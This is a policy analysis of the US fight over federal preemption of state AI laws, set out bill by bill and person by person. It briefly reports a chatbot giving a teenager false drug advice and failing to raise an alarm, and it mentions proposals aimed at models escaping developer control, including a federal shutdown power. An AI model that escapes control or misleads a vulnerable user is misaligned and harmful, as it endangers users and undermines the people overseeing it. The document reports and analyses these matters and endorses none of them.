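Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has attached stricter conditions to preemption. In June 2026 it told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Under the framework it published that week, developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, have a qualified outside evaluator review them, and protect their model weights (Quartz, 2026). Fines would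 rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wanted any preemption clause read narrowly, with doubts resolved in favor of the states (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has talked with governors and supported tighter laws in several states.

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The subjects it would preempt are the core of the three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have blocked new state duties in much the same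 areas, so most of the anger at Anthropic's draft was about what it offered in return for preemption.

Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

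Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He objected in particular that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry."

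Anthropic at first defended its draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the company's proposals "sensible policies." Within days the company said its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He wrote that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and should secure a federal standard stronger and broader than individual states could achieve. The revision would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its own model.

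Cimino defended using courts to guard against abuse of a very large power, though he agreed that the bar could not be so high that the government never used it. He also pointed out that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. California uses them to define which risks a company has to plan for and report on. Anthropic's draft would also use them to limit when the government could stop a model, so a high threshold matters much more there.

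Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also noted that officials might have to rely almost entirely on an evaluator the developer had chosen.

On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that the preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join the lobbying in the coming months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Officially, Anthropic still wants a strong federal law in exchange for narrow preemption. The draft shows how easily such an exchange can lead to overly broad preemption, even when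 the company writing it says it wants strict rules.

### How CCIA reaches $600 billion

The most specific claim about costs comes from CCIA. Wagener published his estimate on November 28, 2025, while Congress was considering preemption for the defense bill. He calculated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035:

1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on contractors in professional services, such as consultants and accountants, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. He multiplies the two to get a 3% gain, and assumes contractors would pass it all on through lower prices. This saves $39 billion.
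2. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Wagener phases this gain in, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. Over the whole period it adds up to about $3.2 trillion.
3. Federal revenue has historically averaged 17.3% of the economy. Applying that share to the $3.2 trillion gives $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

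Almost all of the total therefore depends on Penn Wharton's growth forecast, which estimates the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener credits preemption with the entire gain, as if AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036 without it. But he argues only that without preemption, adoption would slow significantly and most of the benefits would come later. Penn Wharton also published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate removed the moratorium and left states free to regulate.

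The total falls a lot if preemption accounts for only part of AI's growth. In the procurement calculation, Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. If preemption likewise accounted for a fifth of AI's growth, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, and the total would fall to about $151 billion. There is no strong reason to choose a fifth either, because a forecast of AI's overall effect doesn't show how much of it would be due to preemption.

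Six months earlier, Wagener used a similar method in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and reached a much smaller total.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Rise in adoption from uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Growth forecast | Goldman Sachs: 0.4 percentage points a year | Penn Wharton: economy 1.5% larger by 2035 |
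| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled, mainly because Wagener changed how he projected AI's contribution to growth. The increase did not come from new evidence about what state laws cost companies, which neither version measures. The November analysis also cites forecasts from Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, which put AI's annual contribution as high as $5.3 trillion by 2035. Wagener calls his figure conservative because he used the lowest of the four forecasts, but he also credits all of the projected benefits to preemption, and using a low forecast does not make that assumption conservative.

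### What the bill count and other cost evidence show

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. About one bill in nine became law, so the number of bills introduced is a better measure of legislators' interest in AI than of what companies have to obey. The data ran only to July 10, 2025, so the count excludes later laws, including California's SB 53.

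Texas enacted 12 laws, the most of any state, and North Dakota and Utah enacted 10 each, but critics of the patchwork usually mention other states. California had enacted three by then and New York five. CCIA's table gives only the number of laws in each state, so a minor measure counts the same as a comprehensive one. Wagener predicts new state laws will keep conflicting with one another, but he does not identify two enacted laws that a company could not obey together.

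Other business groups offer more direct evidence about compliance costs. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses are worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. He also cites a rule on algorithms from California's privacy regulator that is projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. The survey measures worry, which may not match what these businesses end up spending. The California figure is more useful, but it is the cost of one state's rule, and companies would pay it even if no other state had a rule. A federal law with the same requirements would cost at least as much. The cost of a patchwork is the extra expense of obeying several different rules instead of one equally strict rule, and neither CCIA nor the Chamber isolates it.

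CCIA's estimate also leaves out what people would lose if state protections disappeared. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told S&P Global (2025) that preemption would be a "massive blow" to laws protecting children, workers and privacy. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose data CCIA used, also opposes preemption. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, agreed that a unified standard was desirable but said only Congress could enact one. Readers can accept much of the case for uniform rules without believing the $600 billion figure.

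### Whether converging state laws weaken the argument

If reverse federalism works, state laws will differ less and companies will have less reason to complain of a patchwork. The three frontier laws already overlap heavily, apart from Illinois's audits. Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill that would also require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Each additional state with similar rules adds some filings and fees, but a developer that already complies elsewhere has done most of the work.

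Supporters of a national standard can reply that the convergence among state laws might not last. No state has to keep copying the others, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements. Illinois added audits within a year of California's law. A company planning its next model may care as much about what states will require in three years as about what they require now.

Convergence also strengthens the complaint that large states legislate for everyone else, because most Americans' representatives would never have voted on a national standard copied from California.

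Outside frontier safety, the laws of states such as Colorado, Texas and Connecticut have converged much less. These are also the laws that reach small businesses, so the patchwork argument is more persuasive here. But Obernolte's bills and Anthropic's draft concentrate on frontier developers, so they would leave most of these differences in place. The White House framework could go further, since its limit on states burdening lawful uses of AI might cover a law like Colorado's.

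## The case for leaving states free to legislate

Most defenders of state AI laws would welcome a federal law, but they don't want Congress to take away states' power to act until it has enacted comparable protections. Many want states to stay free to go further even then. State legislators, attorneys general and governors from both parties take this position, as do unions and consumer groups. They argue that Congress has done little, that states can try out different rules, that AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and that companies would use a broad preemption clause to attack laws Congress never meant to displace.

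### Who acts first

The complaint that Congress has left AI to the states is hard to dispute. Congress has passed only narrow measures such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, while states have enacted hundreds of AI laws. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) that most of these laws do things like set up study committees or suggest school curricula. The patchwork of state regulation is therefore less extensive than the number of laws suggests, but so is the protection that states provide today.

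Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who sponsored a bill on chatbot safeguards, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that Congress "just takes too long" and that states see problems first. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, dislikes the idea of a patchwork of state laws and would like a strong federal law, but wants states to keep their powers until Congress passes one.

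Attorneys general have a more practical worry, because they enforce the laws that a federal ban could suspend. In November 2025, 36 of them opposed putting preemption in the defense bill. Their national association, NAAG, lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, including Republican-led Indiana, Louisiana and Tennessee. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* explains that they feared being unable to enforce existing laws or gain new ones, with children most at risk. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told NPR that the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 was "really, genuinely scary" because nobody with the will to enforce the law could have done so. He considers the White House's 2026 framework an improvement, so he seems mainly concerned about a gap in enforcement, not a national standard.

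States have also moved quickly on new products. Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed rules in 2026 on how chatbots interact with people. Three of those states are Republican-led. Moving quickly has a drawback, since a detailed state law can go out of date as easily as a federal one. But a state legislature can usually amend its own law sooner than Congress can amend a federal one.

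### What the states could find out

Defenders of state laws often call the states "laboratories of democracy." The idea comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

States have already tried different approaches to AI law. In 2024, Utah became the first state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, which required companies to disclose when people were dealing with a machine, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Utah also runs an AI policy lab that protects companies from some liability while they work on rules with the state. Its approach led to rules on mental health chatbots in 2025. Illinois adopted the disclosure rules of California and New York and added independent audits, with nearly unanimous support in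 its legislature.

The states' experiment has also produced hardly any results yet. Only California's frontier law is in force, and the three frontier laws are so similar, apart from the audits, that comparing them would not teach Congress much. Comparing discrimination laws would be more useful. Texas punishes intentional discrimination, while Colorado relies on notices and appeals, and in a few years researchers might be able to tell which approach does more for rejected job applicants. Preempting both laws now would end that comparison before it produced results.

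### The fear of lawsuits over unrelated laws

On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the three-year preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. State Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, organized the letter, according to Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Fiefia signed, as did Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois frontier law. The letter shows opposition in many states and both parties, but it doesn't show what most of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators think.

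The clause would have blocked state laws on the development of any AI model. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the lawmakers said these could include laws about models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, laws against building discrimination into a model, and privacy laws. They also predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the clause in court against laws it was not supposed to cover.

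That could happen even if the states eventually won. If a state fined a chatbot company for encouraging a child to harm herself, the company could use the blurry line between development and deployment to argue that Congress had preempted the rule. A judge might suspend the rule during the case, the state would have to pay to defend it, and legislators elsewhere might delay similar laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, made a related complaint in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), saying the draft let big technology companies shape enforcement through the courts.

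The lawmakers overstated the problem when they wrote that the draft would replace state protections with no federal framework at all, since it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and undergo outside audits. Their objection to the draft's breadth was better supported, because Trahan's own office said it would preempt California's law on disclosing training data, which applies to far more than frontier developers.

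Two days later, more than 130 organizations sent Congress their own letter. They did not oppose a national approach but asked for strong federal minimum standards that states could build on, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). They liked some of the draft, including its transparency rules and money for workforce training, but objected to having to accept a ban on state regulation to get them, and called the rest of the draft "wrapping" in the copy posted as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*.

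Unions were blunter, with Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants giving the draft a "hard no." At an April event covered by Bhakta (2026) in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety*, Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said that AI was contributing to unfair automated management and undermining workers' privacy, and that workers needed protection at the federal, state and local levels. Most of those harms come from how employers use AI, and the June draft would largely have left regulation of that use to the states. Her argument is stronger against the White House framework, which would also limit state rules on lawful uses of AI.

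### Doug Fiefia and Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's own bill would have tested how far a Republican state could go. HB 286 applied to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, and put most of its duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Under the substitute text in Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a large developer would have had to:

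- publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks
- publish and follow a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
- summarize its risk assessments publicly before releasing a new or substantially modified model
- report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, or to law enforcement or another public safety agency within 24 hours if a critical incident put lives in imminent danger
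- send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models

Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Whistleblowers could have sued employers that retaliated against them.

Much of this resembles California's SB 53, with child protection rules as the main addition. A developer would have had to report an incident if its chatbot treated a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human had done it. A single teenager's suicide could therefore have triggered a report, though it would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

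A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, 2026, with two members absent. House leaders then called off a floor vote because of unresolved questions (Deseret News, 2026). On February 5, the House "circled" the bill, setting it aside without a vote.

A week later, on February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the office declared the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable." It gave no legal argument and suggested no amendment.

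Utah's Republican leaders also objected to the bill. Cullimore thought states should regulate the products consumers use, not the underlying technology. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids," according to a later Deseret News article (2026), and he sympathized with the administration's worry about states legislating on national security. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning Utah group, said companies would find some of the requirements very difficult to meet. Fiefia had tried to head off such concerns in January, when he told the House committee that the bill would not micromanage algorithms. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he said it asked companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe," to do the same for the public, and to report incidents.

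The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee on March 3 and filed it with the session's failed bills on March 6. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate, but a bill-tracking service's timeline in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that it never left the House. The Senate did reject another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which would have set rules for companion chatbots. The vote was 12–15 on March 5, after the House had passed the bill 68–1, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Schultz had promised to move forward with HB 438, and it would have regulated products roughly as Cullimore, one of its sponsors, had recommended.

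The memo probably made HB 286 much harder to revive, but it can't have caused the first delay. Melissa McKay, a child safety advocate in Utah, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill. The White House has since told NPR that it has never told a state it could not protect children. HB 286 combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk, and because the memo gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell which part the administration considered unfixable.

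Fiefia challenged Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, in a primary on June 23 and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that a Republican can publicly disagree with the White House over AI and still win a primary. It is not evidence that Republicans in his district voted on the basis of AI, since many factors affect primaries.

He will enter the Utah Senate in 2027 and plans to bring the legislation back. Keith reports that lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits this time, but have not settled how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, or how to require audits without expanding the state government.

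### Fiefia's division of labor

On December 1 Fiefia proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, the subject of half of his own bill would become a federal responsibility. The proposal and the bill are compatible if states cover catastrophic risk only until Congress does, and he has said that states are acting because Congress has not.

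His proposal is closer to the FRONTIER Act than his criticism of preemption might suggest. Section 9(b) of that bill would bar state requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a savings clause would keep state rules that protect minors. Utah would probably lose HB 286's safety plan but would have a reasonable chance of keeping its child protection plan.

According to Keith, Fiefia criticized a three-year freeze in the "Frontier AI Act," saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That freeze was in the earlier Great American AI Act draft. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no time limit, so his point about speed applies even more strongly to it.

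### Republicans who oppose preemption

Republicans in Congress have resisted preemption for different reasons. In June 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed to strip the moratorium from the budget bill, and Rand Paul of Kentucky said he would support an amendment to do so, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. John Cornyn of Texas worried about what would happen to his state's new AI law. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* reports that Hawley has since warned about chatbots talking to minors and wants Congress to set limits. It also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the senators who favor state legislation. In the House, Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026.

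Marsha Blackburn, who brought down the 2025 moratorium, has since written a federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She says it would write the president's AI agenda into law. She has consistently wanted federal protections to come before preemption, but supporters of preemption may now be able to win her vote.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida similarly called preemption without a sensible federal framework "amnesty for Big Tech," according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas urged Trump in November 2025 to drop the plan and "protect our kids and communities." Governor Spencer Cox of Utah has said regulation "should be left to the states," according to Mintz (2026). KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws* reported that a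 year earlier he had agreed that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind, but did not want a moratorium to wipe out Utah's approach.

Republican state legislators have put more weight on federalism itself. On March 3, 2026, 51 of them wrote to Trump to protest the pressure on Utah and other states. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called states' rights a principle conservatives had long defended. They offered to work with the administration on consistent rules but said it seemed to want to prevent laws that would hold the industry accountable.

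Other Republicans have sided with the White House. Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring up DeSantis's AI bill because he thought the federal government should take charge. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found the same reluctance in other Republican-led states that March, although Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed chatbot laws that year.

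### Large states, small staffs and Colorado's retreat

Critics of state regulation say that a few large states end up making rules for everyone. A House Judiciary subcommittee put this complaint in the title of a September 2025 hearing, which framed the choice as a nationwide strategy or "Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). The complaint is a serious problem for the laboratory argument, because Brandeis assumed that an experiment would stay inside one state, and a rule that changes how a company trains its only frontier model also affects other states.

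Defenders can reply that the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents, which burdens people in Texas very little and may benefit them. HB 286 also shows that some legislators in smaller, conservative states want similar rules. The objection has much less force against laws on how businesses use AI, and Fiefia's division of labor roughly follows this distinction between frontier laws and laws on use.

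States also have few people who could judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $105,000 a year, which might pay for one employee. That person could check whether a company had published its plan but would struggle to judge whether the plan was good. HB 286 would have let the state spend fines on technical advisers, but only after the state had won a case and the legislature had approved the spending. Illinois partly avoids the problem by making developers hire outside auditors.

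The federal government has more experts than the states, but a federal law would not guarantee that enough of them were assigned to enforce it. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce it, the Great American AI Act would be "just words on paper." Technical expertise also matters less in cases of fraud or deceptive chatbots, where state attorneys general can use the investigators and consumer complaints they already have.

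Colorado is the critics' best example of a state acting too soon, because it replaced its 2024 law before ever applying it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has acknowledged the risk of a patchwork, but in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* he rejected a broad moratorium with no substantive federal framework behind it. Defenders can say that Colorado corrected its own mistake within two years, and that a similar mistake by Congress would have affected every state. However, Colorado made the correction without learning whether its original rules would have reduced discrimination. Businesses and the governor had pushed for changes, and, as Jung recounts, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, with the Justice Department joining the case against Colorado two weeks later.

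## The divided Democratic majority

From January, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach a vote in either chamber, but they disagree about preemption. Some would give up part of the states' authority in return for binding federal duties on AI developers. Others would reject any federal law that overrides stronger state protections. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington goes further and wants to require every AI company to obtain federal permission to operate, while leaving state laws in force.

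### The Democrats behind the June draft

The Democrats who signed on to the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act were Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to youraireference.pages.dev's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026). They accepted a three-year halt to state laws on AI development in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers.

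Trahan's first reason was urgency. Roll Call reported her saying that AI's threats to national security, safety and workers were "here and growing by the day," and that the draft would address them without "smothering American innovation." Peters has put more weight on the drawbacks of a patchwork of state laws.

The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan made a more detailed case in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It argued that the draft would turn the best parts of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. Some Democrats feared that the Trump administration would not enforce those standards. The office answered that state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government, so Washington would not be "a single point of failure."

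Money was another part of the case. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, which currently receives $15 million. It would also have let the center pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Utah's HB 286, by comparison, might have paid for one employee. But an authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill.

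Trahan's staff defended preempting AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, arguing that it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. They also said that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. The second argument does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored the following month, because that bill's preemption clause has no end date.

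### Ted Lieu and the House AI commission

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy announced on the day the draft came out that it could not support it, saying the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The commission, a Democratic panel led by Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, was preparing policies for a possible majority.

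The commission also rejected the draft as a starting point. Bloomberg Government's op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* had defended the draft and called it the start of "a serious national conversation," but the commission said that many of the companies, unions and civil society groups it had consulted agreed that the document could not be the basis for "productive dialogue." The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the preemption clause.

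Lieu was the leading House Democrat who undercut the draft. Because he was then vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, his opposition suggested that Trahan could not win her party's support for it. On June 9 he said that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself" and not for the party's leaders or the whole caucus. He said he shared Trahan's sense of urgency, but that a bill needed the support of members and outside groups before it could advance. He promised that the commission would give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, its own framework by the end of the year.

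Lieu did not oppose preemption, at least in December 2025, when he told a conference that state-by-state rules were inefficient and "not ideal." Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reports that he still considered them justified until Congress set a "reasonable standard." In his view, federal law could then displace state rules, but those rules could not "simply be replaced with nothing." His objection at the time, much like Senator Blackburn's, was to a moratorium without federal protections.

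His position since the election is harder to reconcile with a national standard. On November 9, 2026, he said he would reject a bill that made federal rules a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He may have become less willing to compromise, or he may always have meant that federal law should displace only weaker or conflicting state rules. In the same interview, he asked the technology industry whether it wanted "the federal government to do it" or 50 states. But if federal law were only a floor, companies could face both federal and state rules.

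Lieu's views matter more now than they did in June. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, making him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, and he is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor. He also knows Obernolte well from leading the House's bipartisan AI task force with him in the previous Congress.

### A federal power that states could not easily copy

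Lieu wants Congress to pass a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, before the new members arrive. He introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill would require operators of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

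The bill would cover a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices and, if the operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered incident would also have to happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as introduced might not have covered it.

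Congress could probably close that gap by giving the department this power, without settling the wider dispute over state laws. The bill is therefore some evidence that Democrats can get Republican support for safeguards one at a time, although it has not left the Homeland Security Committee.

### Committee leaders, party leaders and the Senate

Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its likely next chair. Majority Leader Scalise said in June that he looked to that committee, not Obernolte, for AI legislation. In July Pallone threatened a nationwide moratorium on data centers if Democrats won the House, according to Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. He wanted construction to stop unless Congress put guardrails on the technology. The moratorium would not limit state legislation, so it does not show which state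 laws he would be willing to preempt. But it would give Democrats something besides preemption to bargain with, because AI companies need the data centers.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell would be in line to chair the Commerce Committee if she remains its senior Democrat. She opposed the 2025 moratorium, but that does not establish what she would accept in exchange for strong federal safeguards.

Jeffries has talked more about acting quickly than about state law. On September 13, before the election, he said Congress had to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That week, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

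Since the election, Democrats have mostly promised to do more about AI, but their promises leave open whether federal law will preempt state AI laws. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), published on November 7, reports that lawmakers, aides and advocates expected a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centers in January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December Democrats were concentrating on preventing the technology's worst harms.

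Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, has taken the most drastic position, declaring AI a national emergency and calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026), he describes his colleagues as "beginning to wake up" after an election in which AI was a major issue. A pause would make the frontier laws less important for future models, but it would not decide who regulates the chatbots and hiring tools that companies already sell.

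### Jayapal's federal charters

Jayapal, a former chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released her National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026. It is a framework for legislation and not yet a bill. She said anyone who wants to run an AI company in the United States would "have to obtain a public charter."

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that under Jayapal's proposal, Congress itself would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve charters for smaller companies, oversee compliance and manage federal testing. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

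Jayapal compares the system to national bank charters, but a federal regulator grants those, not Congress. Requiring a vote of Congress would give lawmakers a recurring say over each of the largest developers and give those developers a strong reason to lobby every member. A divided Congress could also put a company out of business by failing to vote.

A chartered company would have to accept many conditions:

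- It could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network.
- Its board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- Its executives would certify its safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
- Its high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release.
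- Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

This could disrupt Amazon, for example, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's Seattle district. Amazon rents out computing power, builds its own Nova models and runs one of the world's largest retail businesses. Because the framework would also bar AI companies from owning retailers, Amazon would apparently have to separate its model building from both its cloud division and its retail business to keep building models.

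Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company," so a hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays can't tell whether it would need a charter. *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, Jayapal's October 10, 2026, op-ed in The Capitol Forum, begins with Sam, a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about using drugs. She wrote that the chatbot gave him false medical information and did not alert anyone when he had trouble breathing. To address a case like his, the definition would need to cover at least the developers of general-purpose chatbots, but it would not need to cover the hospital.

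The new federal powers in Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's AI framework would not preempt or replace federal, state or local laws, according to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The framework would confirm that existing laws apply to AI, so prosecutors and plaintiffs would not have to wait for judges to decide the point case by case. A company that broke those laws could face the state's penalty and also lose its national charter.

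A developer would therefore have to satisfy the charter authority and every state. For companies that complain of a patchwork, this would be worse than what they face now. Even so, a bill based on the framework might not protect every state law. If the authority approved a model and a state then banned it, the developer could argue that the ban obstructed the federal decision. The airbag case described earlier shows why a savings clause might not rule out that argument.

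### Whether to bargain now or hold out

Trahan's group negotiated while Republicans controlled both chambers. Any Democrat who wanted a federal frontier AI law needed Republican partners, and those partners wanted preemption. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum pointed out in November that Democrats could now push for stronger safeguards instead of making such concessions, Broadband Breakfast reported.

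Trahan had already begun to do so. On November 19, about two weeks after the election, she outlined revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would preserve stronger state laws. She was the Democrat most closely associated with the compromise, and the revisions would reverse much of what she had conceded. She had not yet published the text of a new bill.

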